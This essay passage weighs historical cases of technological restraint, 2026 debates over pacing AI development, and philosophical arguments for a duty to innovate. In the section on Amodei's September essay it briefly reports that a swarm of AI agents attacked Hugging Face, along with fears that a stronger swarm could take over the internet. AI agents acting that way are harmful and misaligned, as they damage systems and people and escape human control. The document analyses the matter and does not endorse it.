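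Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* is a statistical study of how quickly countries adopted new technologies over about two hundred years. Countries did so faster when power was spread among many states than when a few dominated, as Dafoe's account predicts. Milner and Solstad argue that leaders modernize partly to avoid attack or coercion. However, their data concern technologies that somebody had already built, so they provide little evidence about whether competition makes the first version inevitable.

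Dafoe's mechanism works only if rivals can hurt one another and the technology helps them do it. It should therefore fail when competition is weak, as it was for Japan. It should also fail when rivals agree to abstain and can verify each other's compliance, or when a group can get the same advantage another way. Dafoe says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, so there may be more room for restraint today than for most of history.

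### Weapons that most states did without

In 1963 President Kennedy said that fifteen, twenty or twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine have them. Few technologies have been more useful to a state that fears invasion, yet many states that could have built the bomb chose not to. Sweden worked toward one and gave up in the late 1960s. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programs in the 1970s and 1980s under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990.

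Each of the exceptions to Dafoe's mechanism played some part. American allies had a substitute for the bomb in the United States' promise to defend them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, nearly all states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. South Africa's fears eased when the war in nearby Angola wound down. States with a dangerous enemy and no protector they trusted, such as Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, were more likely to build the bomb. The treaty limited only the spread of the bomb, and the five states that had tested one before 1968 all still have it.

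Those five have at times restrained one another. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build almost no defenses against long-range missiles, and each could use satellites to see whether the other complied. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. It is one of the few cases in which the two leading rivals both gave up a military technology, though neither was confident the defenses would work.

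Biological weapons are an example of an arms ban without inspections. They could kill on the scale of nuclear weapons for much less money, but they act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. President Nixon ended the American offensive program in 1969. The United States already had nuclear weapons and little reason to develop a cheap alternative that poorer countries could copy. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned developing or possessing biological weapons but set up no system for checking compliance.

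The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons program. Its scientists prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Many of them worked in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted it had existed.

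So a major power cheated for almost two decades, as one would expect from Dafoe's account, but this did not push any other country into a biological arms race. The Americans did not resume their program because they didn't know the extent of the Soviet one, and a secret weapon puts no pressure on rivals. The weapons also gave the Soviet Union no advantage that anyone has detected. An unverifiable ban can hold back most countries if the ones that cheat gain little, but such a ban would be a poor model for a technology that let a single cheater dominate everyone else.

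### Cloning, gene editing, supersonic travel and mirror life

Scottish researchers cloned a sheep, Dolly, in 1996, and Chinese researchers reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Nobody is known to have cloned a human. Many countries forbid it, although the declaration the United Nations adopted in 2005 is nonbinding. This restraint has lasted about thirty years, but countries have given up little by it. Cloning would help a few infertile couples, and a government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades to learn whether the clones were interested in science.

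Editing the genes of embryos, which makes changes that children can pass on to their own children, could prevent some inherited diseases and might one day make people healthier or more intelligent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

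Countries have held back from creating gene-edited children without any treaty that commits them all, which makes this one of the most striking cases of restraint. But they have had practical reasons to hold back. The methods are still prone to error, parents at risk of passing on a disease can usually screen their embryos instead, and any national advantage would appear only when the edited children grew up. In 2025 two American startups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, set out to develop embryo editing, so commercial competition may test this restraint before rivalry between states does.

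The supersonic airliner Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, half the usual time. The US Congress stopped funding an American equivalent in 1971, and in 1973 regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. The ban lasted until 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it. Only fourteen Concordes entered commercial service. The ban made the market smaller, but the plane also burned a lot of fuel, and airlines without it could carry more people more cheaply in jumbo jets.

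Meanwhile, every major air force bought supersonic fighters despite the noise. A government could let its airlines fly slowly without losing anything important, but a slow fighter loses to a fast one. Both kinds of aircraft depend on much the same physics, so the contrast is good evidence for Dafoe's view that rivalry matters more than feasibility.

Scientists are holding back from making mirror bacteria, which no one is yet able to make. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognize such an organism and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread unchecked. Some of these scientists had been working toward making mirror cells.

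A group of researchers recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence shows that they would be safe. The researchers thought the necessary techniques were probably at least ten years away. Some drugs made from mirror molecules last longer in the body, but chemists can make those without the bacteria. Holding back meant giving up almost nothing, and after two years it is too early to say whether the restraint will last. The case shows that researchers can turn against a goal in their own field before companies or armies have invested in it.

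### Did anyone give up much?

A skeptic could object that most of these technologies offered little to the people who did without them. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has looked for harder cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three cases that the researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied.

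The form of geoengineering Heninger considered would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists and activists have opposed even small experiments, and for decades researchers hardly discussed the idea. After a prominent scientist broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years.

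Heninger's second case is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and the United States regulated it so heavily that the cost of building a plant rose about tenfold. The other case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have made covid vaccines available more than a month sooner. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at more than a trillion dollars and at least 100,000 lives. Regulators had reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something good.

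These are large sums, but most of the benefits would have gone to people other than those who held back. AI Impacts admits that this is the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting temptation. A country that received 1 percent of the gains from geoengineering would get $10 billion a year at the low end of the estimate, but it might spend as much to get it and would anger everyone who objected. Pfizer would not have earned trillions from a faster trial. Italy paid more for its electricity, but no neighbor invaded it. In Dafoe's terms, giving up these technologies made the world poorer but didn't make anyone much weaker than a rival.

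In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), one of the group's founders, replies that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. She lists fracking, genetically modified food and recreational drugs among the valuable technologies that people have slowed. Regulators in the United States barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year. Some technologies are delayed even though nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

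The penicillin example also supports Dafoe, though. The drug went eleven years in peacetime without being mass-produced, but once the Second World War had begun and armies needed it, the British and American governments achieved this within about five years.

Grace's strongest point concerns technologies that would hurt whoever built them. People could make a machine that sprays excrement in its user's eyes, she observes, but nobody does. If superintelligent AI would probably kill its makers along with everyone else, there is no more commercial reason to build it than to build that machine. The argument is right, but whether it restrains companies depends on what they believe. A company that puts the risk at 5 percent and expects to become the richest in history will be tempted to build it even if the true risk is 80 percent.

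Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need analysis. A case helps answer the skeptic only if people gave up a real advantage, and it is often hard to tell whether they did or whether the technology was worse than the alternatives.

The objection applies least to nuclear weapons, which were extremely useful, yet most states capable of building them went without them. But the states that held back were mostly behind the leaders, and they had allies protecting them, inspectors monitoring them, or both. For advanced AI, the United States and China would have to hold back while leading. The nearest precedent is a treaty limiting missile defenses, and those defenses might not have worked.

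AI also has many more uses than a bomb. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, argue that the deepest military changes arguably come from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, rather than narrow ones such as nuclear weapons. States have sometimes done without a particular weapon, but none could remain a major power without electricity. Any large country is therefore very unlikely to give up AI altogether. It might still agree to stop training more powerful models and use the ones it already had, much as many countries have nuclear power stations but no nuclear weapons.

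### Amodei's three positions on slowing down

Amodei's 2026 essays show how quickly a claim that slowing is impossible can change. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on January 26 and reported the same day in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His reasons closely resemble Dafoe's. He argued that the formula for powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody has a meaningful way to stop them. He added that powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment people invented the transistor.

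Amodei did see a way to achieve "slight moderation". Democracies could deny their rivals advanced chips and the machines to make them, and use the resulting lead to build more carefully. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He points out that the extra time can't exceed the lead, which may be short if everyone is racing to get one. When Amodei published another essay in June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticized him for treating cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies against autocracies.

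In September Amodei wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He was alarmed by how quickly AI was helping to build better AI, and by the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He still thought that the pause some researchers had demanded in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. His plan for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, has three steps:

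- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much as an employee would have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify them.

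Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, supported slowing down. Then in November Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing was infeasible and undesirable, but he also outlined legislation that would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI.

These statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because pacing AI development is different from pausing it. The January and September statements are the hardest to fit together. In September Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels. In January he had thought that AI might be able to build its own successors within one or two years, so a delay of that length would be a substantial slowdown. He had also allowed in January that stronger action might become necessary if there were better evidence of imminent danger. That explains why he came to think slowing was desirable,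 but not how a substantial slowdown went from untenable to possible in eight months, while the situation with chips, China and the formula for building AI stayed much the same.

A better explanation is that the January claim was partly a forecast of what companies and governments would be willing to do, and a frightening summer made them more willing to slow down. If so, AI is inevitable only while they are unwilling to slow down, and that is easier to change than Amodei thought. He wrote in January that the belief that AI will inevitably destroy humanity is false and self-fulfilling, but the belief that nobody will slow down can also be self-fulfilling.

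Carlsmith shows how this could happen between two countries. Suppose you think that if you build superintelligence first there is a 50 percent chance that everyone dies, and that if your rival builds it first the chance is 60 percent. If neither of you rushes, it is 10 percent. If you expect your rival to rush, you have a strong reason to rush as well, because being first lowers the risk and gives you more influence over the world that follows. But if you expect your rival to wait, count extinction as 0, a world that you lead as 1 and a world that your rival leads as *v*. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5. If waiting leads to a world halfway between yours and your rival's, it is worth

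0.9 × (1 + *v*) / 2

which is more than 0.5 whenever *v* is greater than 1/9. Unless you think that a world led by your rival would be barely better than extinction, you should wait if your rival will. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a hare. It gives more hope than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing whatever the other does.

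The model's weakness is that both governments have to believe something like these numbers. Carlsmith says that leaders who don't take the danger seriously would rush regardless and would not want an agreement. The two governments would also need to be able to check on each other. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it does not require rare materials or large factories. Nielsen replies that a lock won't stop a determined burglar but is still worth having.

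Training the most advanced AI requires rare and expensive equipment, so inspectors could look for it, as they do for uranium. But Carlsmith thinks research on better algorithms would be much harder to monitor. AI Impacts adds that a data center training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

In principle, rivals could also build a substitute. Carlsmith describes a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and instead build "tool AI" that people would direct. If such tools offered most of the benefits, rivals would feel less pressure to go further. Carlsmith suspects that relying on them would mean giving up more of the benefits than Aguirre hopes.

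### What happened after the call to slow down

Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with evaluators. On September 29 President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Amodei said advocated similar steps across the industry. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The White House also took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps could make a later agreement easier to verify, but they do not limit how fast anyone trains a model.

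Agreements between companies raised questions under competition law, which exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the subscribers alleged the companies' leaders had formed such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

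The lawsuit illustrates a difficulty with pacing by voluntary agreement. The law requires companies to compete, and competition makes each of them afraid to slow down alone. Legislation avoids this problem within a country because it binds every company at once, which is one reason Carlsmith is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties. Besides the speed limits, Amodei's outline for a law includes risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. He would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause by carelessness even if they had followed the law.

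In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of this and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. But he thinks Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. He also objects to Anthropic's attempt to improve the industry by being at the front of it. Competitors may copy its safety practices, but they also have to match its speed. Lifland, who wants an attempt at a pause, and Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, both think pacing as Amodei describes it leaves too much to the companies.

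Nobody has yet measured a slowdown. Amodei writes in the November essay that "now everything is happening faster". That month, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its agents had completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, shortened its forecasts for advanced AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). This evidence does not prove that pacing has failed, because OpenAI's figures mostly cover the months before September and Amodei's proposed speed limits are not law.

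A modest slowdown would also be hard to detect. Lifland estimated that the waiting period Amodei wants would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a two-month delay would leave that length at about 71 percent of what it would otherwise have been. In late 2025 the evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours, but the margin of error ran from under two hours to more than twenty, which is too wide to reveal a 29 percent shortfall.

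Direct checks would work better. An evaluator with access to a company's systems could record when a model finished training, what tests followed, and how long the company waited before using it to build the next one. If several companies published these dates, outsiders could see whether any of them had waited when a competitor did not.

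## A duty to develop technology for its benefits

If AI helps scientists cure a disease, more people will die of that disease if AI is slowed. Many supporters of AI infer that anyone able to build it has a duty to do so quickly, whatever their competitors do. Philosophers had already made similar arguments about medicine and engineering. Those arguments do support a duty, but it is harder to show that they support a duty to build any particular technology.

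### Medical research as rescue

The modern ethics of medical research grew out of scandals. Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, and from 1932 to 1972 American researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, left 412 poor Black men with syphilis untreated so that they could observe the disease. The rules that followed concentrate on protecting volunteers. Harris (2005), in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, thought this attitude had gone too far, because it treated taking part in research as an optional and probably reckless kindness. John Harris, a British bioethicist, argued that people have a duty to pursue, support and take part in research. One of his arguments is about rescue:

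1. If we can prevent serious harm at a reasonable cost to ourselves, we should, and if we don't, we are responsible for the harm.
2. Diseases do serious harm, and in many cases nobody can relieve it without medical research.
3. So we should support medical research.

His other argument is that nearly everyone has gained from vaccines, antibiotics and clean water, and that it is unfair to accept the benefits of a shared practice without contributing to it.

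Harris mostly discusses small contributions, such as giving a blood sample despite a fear of needles or letting researchers keep tissue removed in surgery. He compares taking part in a research trial to jury service, which British citizens must do when called. He also requires that the expected benefit justify the burden on research subjects, other individuals and society, a condition that matters a great deal for dangerous technology.

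Iain Brassington replied in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* (2007) that patients aren't free riders, because they already pay for medicine through taxes and insurance. He added that research is only one way of rescuing people, and that buying food for the hungry may come first. Chan and Harris answered in *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (2008) that somebody who pays 50p toward a £10 fare still hasn't paid their way. They also argued that if everyone on a beach has chipped in for a lifeguard who then wanders off, the swimmers must still help a drowning person. On other kinds of rescue, they argued that someone on the way to a research appointment should stop to pull a child out of a pond, but should go back to the research the next day.

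The pond example shows that a more urgent duty can take precedence over research without cancelling the duty to support it. But it doesn't show that people should spend the next day supporting research rather than doing something else good. Shapshay and Pimple made this objection in *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* (2007). They accepted that beneficence and fairness create obligations, but only imperfect ones, which people can meet in many ways. They seem to be right, since a nurse, a vaccine volunteer and a donor to famine relief may all be doing their share.

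*Why participating in (certain) scientific research is a moral duty* argues that taking part in medical research is like keeping to a social contract. Everyone has reason to accept the contract, because good health care requires continuous research and nobody knows what care they will need. This is a better argument than an appeal to gratitude for past discoveries, but people agreeing to such a contract would also want to limit its dangers, since they wouldn't know whether they would end up needing a cure or living next to the laboratory.

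Brassington also held that rescuing people now matters more than rescuing them later. Chan and Harris disagreed, arguing that a person who expects a child to drown tomorrow has a duty to fence the pool today. They thought uncertainty was a better reason than time to give future rescues less weight. In their view, though, research can make up for its uncertainty by saving far more people. For example, a project with a 1 percent chance of saving a thousand people saves ten on average, which is better than a certain rescue of one. Anyone who accepts this reasoning must also apply it to small chances of great harm.

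Chan and Harris's view that one person can discharge the duty for everyone is equally important for AI. They say what matters is that somebody gets the swimmer out of the water. Similarly, if one team cures a disease, nobody else has a duty to cure it by a different method.

### Inventing a way out of a dilemma

In *Engineering and the Problem of Moral Overload* (2012), van den Hoven, Lokhorst and van de Poel derive a duty to innovate from conflicts between duties. They take the term "moral overload" from the economist Timur Kuran, who used it for situations in which no available option satisfies all of a person's values. Even the best choice then leaves something undone, which people feel guilt or regret about. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1980 that this regret should lead people to avoid such conflicts. On her view, we have a second-order duty, meaning a duty about our other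 duties, to arrange our lives and institutions so that we can do everything we ought to do.

Van den Hoven and colleagues argue that if a technology would let people meet obligations that otherwise conflict, somebody should develop it. Suppose new neighbors invite you to a party that you feel obliged to attend, but you also have to look after your baby and can't find a sitter. A baby monitor lets you do both, so if nobody had invented it, somebody should. They make the same argument about cameras that protect privacy, industry that doesn't pollute and weapons precise enough to spare civilians, though they warn that somebody would need to check whether such weapons work as advertised.

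The logic of the argument is worth spelling out. Let O mean "it ought to be the case that" and M mean "it is possible that". Marcus's principle for two duties, A and B, is

O(OA ∧ OB → M(A ∧ B))

In words, it ought to be the case that whenever we ought to do A and ought to do B, we can do both. To derive a duty to develop a technology T, we also need the premise that we can do both only with T. If either of two technologies would make both possible, the argument yields a duty to develop one or the other, and we have to choose between them on other grounds, including safety.

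People can also avoid many dilemmas without new technology, by not making two promises they can't both keep or by changing institutions. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic*, a later article on moral overload, points out that governments made some of the pandemic's dilemmas more likely by cutting health care budgets beforehand. Van den Hoven and colleagues accept that innovation may be institutional, and they warn against technical solutions to social problems such as world hunger, which arguably depends more on how food, income and land are distributed than on how much food farmers can grow.

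New technology can also create dilemmas. Nuclear power reduces greenhouse emissions but leaves waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and prenatal tests present parents with choices that earlier parents never faced. Van den Hoven and colleagues conclude that engineers should make sure the technologies they develop actually help people meet their obligations. The principle can therefore count against building a technology.

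For advanced AI it does both. Suppose that only a very powerful AI could cure some disease, and that building it now would endanger everybody. People with duties to cure the sick and not to endanger bystanders would then be morally overloaded. Under Marcus's principle, they should change the situation until they can meet both duties, rather than choose the cure and accept the danger. They could learn to control such an AI before building it, or find a safer way to the cure.

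### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which makes a much stronger claim. Its argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. AI can save lives.
2. Slowing AI will therefore cost lives.
3. When people prevent an AI from existing, the deaths it would have prevented are "a form of murder".

In support of the first premise, Andreessen says that medicine is in the "stone age" compared with what people and AI could achieve together (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). His firm still promotes the manifesto, and in January 2026 reposted a conversation about it between Horowitz and Andreessen (2023).

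404 Media accused Andreessen of fighting a strawman, and Fortune (2023) asked whether anybody was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. Hardly anyone was, but the pause that Lifland now proposes would cover the most capable general models, which scientists also use, so it could unintentionally delay some cures. Fortune also asked about the lives that AI might end, which is a stronger objection to the second premise. A slowdown would increase deaths overall only if AI would save more people in the meantime than it would kill, and Andreessen assumes this without arguing for it.

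The third premise depends on an old dispute about whether letting someone die is as bad as killing them. Most people think it isn't. The British philosopher Philippa Foot granted in 1967 that there is something wrong with us if we let people in poor countries starve, but insisted that this is different from sending them poisoned food. The American philosopher James Rachels replied in 1975 with two cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones plans to do the same, but the boy slips, hits his head and drowns while Jones watches. Jones seems no better than Smith. Chan and Harris agree with Rachels that failing to prevent harm is as reprehensible as doing it.

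Even if they are right, that isn't enough to support Andreessen's charge of murder. Rachels's cases feel alike largely because both men want the boy dead. Murder normally requires an intention to kill or at least to do grave harm, and an official who delays an AI model until somebody has tested it doesn't want anyone to die. At worst, the official would be guilty of a terrible mistake.

Andreessen could reply that people who slow AI stop others from helping, which is worse than failing to help. Holding back a swimmer who is on the way to save a drowning child is indeed much worse than staying on the beach. But it also matters what the rescuer would do to other people. In a later paper, Foot imagined people racing in a jeep to save five others from the tide, along a narrow road where one person lies trapped. They may not drive over that person to reach the five, and anyone who stopped them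 would be doing right. Whether it is wrong to hold back AI developers likewise depends on how much danger they are creating for others.

The third premise is also hard to keep from applying to almost everyone. If deaths that a missing technology would have prevented count as murder, then a government commits murder when it rejects a grant proposal for a drug that would have worked, and so does an investor who turns down the company that would have made it. Venture firms, including Andreessen's, reject most of the companies that ask them for money. Spending on AI could count as murder too. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that some malaria programs save a life for roughly $5,000. At that rate, spending a billion dollars on a data center instead of those programs would amount to 200,000 murders, provided the programs could have used the money equally well.

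Andreessen can avoid this by saying that he means only people who actively block a technology. But the charge of murder would still apply too widely, since every agency that requires trials before a company may sell a drug blocks that drug for a time. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, until the manufacturer supplied better evidence of its safety. The drug turned out to have caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, which Kelsey didn't know when she began asking questions. If thalidomide had been a safe drug that saved lives, her questions would have led to deaths by delaying it, and she would still have been right to ask them.

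Andreessen is still right that delay can kill, and that people who propose it should count those deaths. This is an important reason, but one to weigh against others, as in any decision about medicine.

### Building a technology and sharing it

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, by Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. It opens with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. The belt has since saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in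 the United States alone.

Both stories are about people who already had something valuable and had to decide whether to share it, so neither shows whether the Chamberlens would have done wrong by never working on forceps. Most of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments for their claim also concern sharing.

| Argument | Why everyone has a claim | What follows for people who have built nothing yet |
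|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People can't secure adequate food, health and education without technology | Perhaps a duty to develop what basic rights depend on, until everyone's basic needs are met |
| Global benefit | Spreading a technology can do enormous good at a comparatively small cost | A duty to develop it, if the cost of doing so is also comparatively small |
| Circumstances of birth | People's prospects depend heavily on where they happen to be born, which is unfair | A duty to reduce the unfairness, with new technology or in other ways |
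| Tree of knowledge | Inventors draw on knowledge and labor from all over the world | Little, since they have not yet profited from it as inventors do |
| Economic institutions | The rules of the world economy leave many people in deprivation | A duty to help remedy the injustice, with new technology or in other ways |

The argument from global benefit comes closest to establishing a duty to build. Its demanding version relies on act consequentialism, the theory that everyone must always do whatever has the best results overall. On that theory, people who could create a hugely beneficial technology must do so unless they could do something better. Because the theory is contested, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh prefer a weaker principle, that we ought to do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice. This principle works well for sharing a technology that already exists, but building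 advanced AI takes enormous sums of money and years of people's work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the sacrifice should be judged relative to the gain, which may be vast.

That answer may deal with the burden on the builders, but it doesn't address the risk to everyone else. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat controlling risk as a separate question. They apply their claim only to technology that can be expected to do enormous good, and they say AI might not meet this standard. Their argument therefore can't show that AI is worth building, because it assumes that this has already been established.

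Human rights give a narrower but firmer reason to develop technology. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty, commits states to take steps toward the "development and the diffusion of science". If a government can't protect its people's health without a medicine that nobody has made, it has reason to help pay for developing one. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that this reason no longer applies once people's basic needs are met. They also doubt that AI is necessary for most human rights today, though they think it could become necessary.

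Their paper also addresses which technologies people should develop and for whom. It supports designing AI applications together with people in countries that markets have neglected. A developer who accepted this as a duty might put more effort into AI that diagnoses tuberculosis on a cheap phone and less into AI that writes advertisements.

### Penicillin, a vaccine, a virus and AI

These arguments diverge when applied to particular technologies. Penicillin is close to the ideal case, but only from 1940. In 1928 nobody could have had a duty to mass-produce Fleming's discovery, because nobody yet knew that it was a medicine. At most, scientists had a reason to investigate. In May 1940 a team at Oxford gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them with penicillin. Only those four survived. From then on the promise was large and well founded, the drug endangered hardly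 anyone except the patients who agreed to take it, and doctors had few alternatives. Anyone who could have helped to produce it had a strong reason to do so. But developing it was not enough, because researchers in the Tuskegee study went on leaving men with syphilis untreated after they knew that penicillin cured the disease.

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, and their families can't pay enough to make a vaccine very profitable. Scientists created RTS,S in 1987, and it took until 2021 to become the first malaria vaccine that the World Health Organization recommended for wide use. Some volunteers in its trials let infected mosquitoes bite them, with doctors ready to cure them, which is the kind of contribution Harris wanted people to make. Bed nets and drugs also save people from malaria, so donors could reasonably have disagreed about priorities,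 but a vaccine was still needed.

No individual could have developed the malaria vaccine. *Just a Cog in the Machine?*, an article about nanotechnology researchers, draws on the philosopher Stephanie Collins's view that individuals may have a duty to organize a group that can do something morally pressing if nobody has a duty to do it, or if too many of the people who have that duty neglect it. The reasoning also applies to restraint. No single AI researcher can make the industry careful, but researchers may have a duty to organize to do so.

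In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. More than half of the people with confirmed infections up to that point had died, and the researchers wanted to learn which mutations should worry public health officials. This too was medical research meant to prevent serious harm, but it fails Harris's condition about the burden on society. The benefit was uncertain, scientists could learn much of the same by monitoring wild viruses and studying their parts separately, and an escape could have killed a great many people who had not agreed to the risk. A general duty to prevent pandemics does not create a duty to make that virus, and it counts strongly against making it.

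Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In 2022 the company and its partners published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, free of charge. AlphaFold looks more like penicillin than like the virus, because it does one thing and doesn't act on its own, and scientists decide what to do with its predictions. To turn those predictions into cures, researchers still have to find drugs and test them. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data*, an article on electronic health records, extends the same kind of duty to patients, who may be obliged to let researchers use their records when the burden on them is minimal, unless the research would make injustice worse. Medical AI also learns from such records.

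Narrow tools carry risks as well. In 2022 scientists at a small American drug company reported that they had changed software designed to avoid toxic molecules so that it searched for them instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Turning a proposal into a weapon takes skill and materials, and companies can restrict who uses such software. The danger therefore calls for precautions, but it doesn't cancel the reason to develop the tool.

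Superintelligence might do more good than all the other technologies combined, and the arguments from rescue and fairness don't rule it out. But it lacks nearly everything that made the case for penicillin strong. Its benefits are a forecast, with no experiment like the one on mice to support them, and nobody yet knows how to control it. Building it would put everyone alive at risk, and they can't decline to take part.

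### Who may act, and what only general AI could do

Harris does allow societies to impose burdens on people without their individual consent, and his examples include jury service, taxation, quarantine, and vaccination as a condition of attending school. In each case a public authority imposes the burden under laws that, at least in a democracy, voters can change. A company that trained superintelligence would expose everyone to a danger that no such law had authorized. A beachgoer may swim out to a drowning child without asking anyone's permission because the attempt endangers only the swimmer. Even if humanity has a duty to develop superintelligence to cure disease, it doesn't follow that a private company may carry out that duty on its own judgment.

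Defenders of rapid development can still reasonably reply that general AI may find cures that nothing else will. People have to choose the questions that narrow tools work on, and for conditions such as Alzheimer's disease nobody may know the right question yet. Many of the thousands of rare diseases also have too few patients to attract a research team. A general system could read the whole literature, propose experiments and learn from the results for every disease at once. In *Machines of Loving Grace* Amodei predicted that such AI could fit the next fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. If that is even roughly right, waiting for narrow tools would lead to an enormous number of preventable deaths.

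The reply is a strong argument against relying on narrow AI forever, but a weaker one for building superintelligence soon. General AI already exists in less powerful forms, and scientists could keep using existing models during a pause on training more powerful ones. Amodei also concedes in that essay that cells grow at their own pace and clinical trials take time, so greater intelligence would speed up some parts of medicine much more than others. Most importantly, the argument, like the duty to innovate, depends on the technology being the only way to get the benefit. Nobody can tell today which diseases can be cured only with superintelligence, because nobody has finished trying the safer methods.

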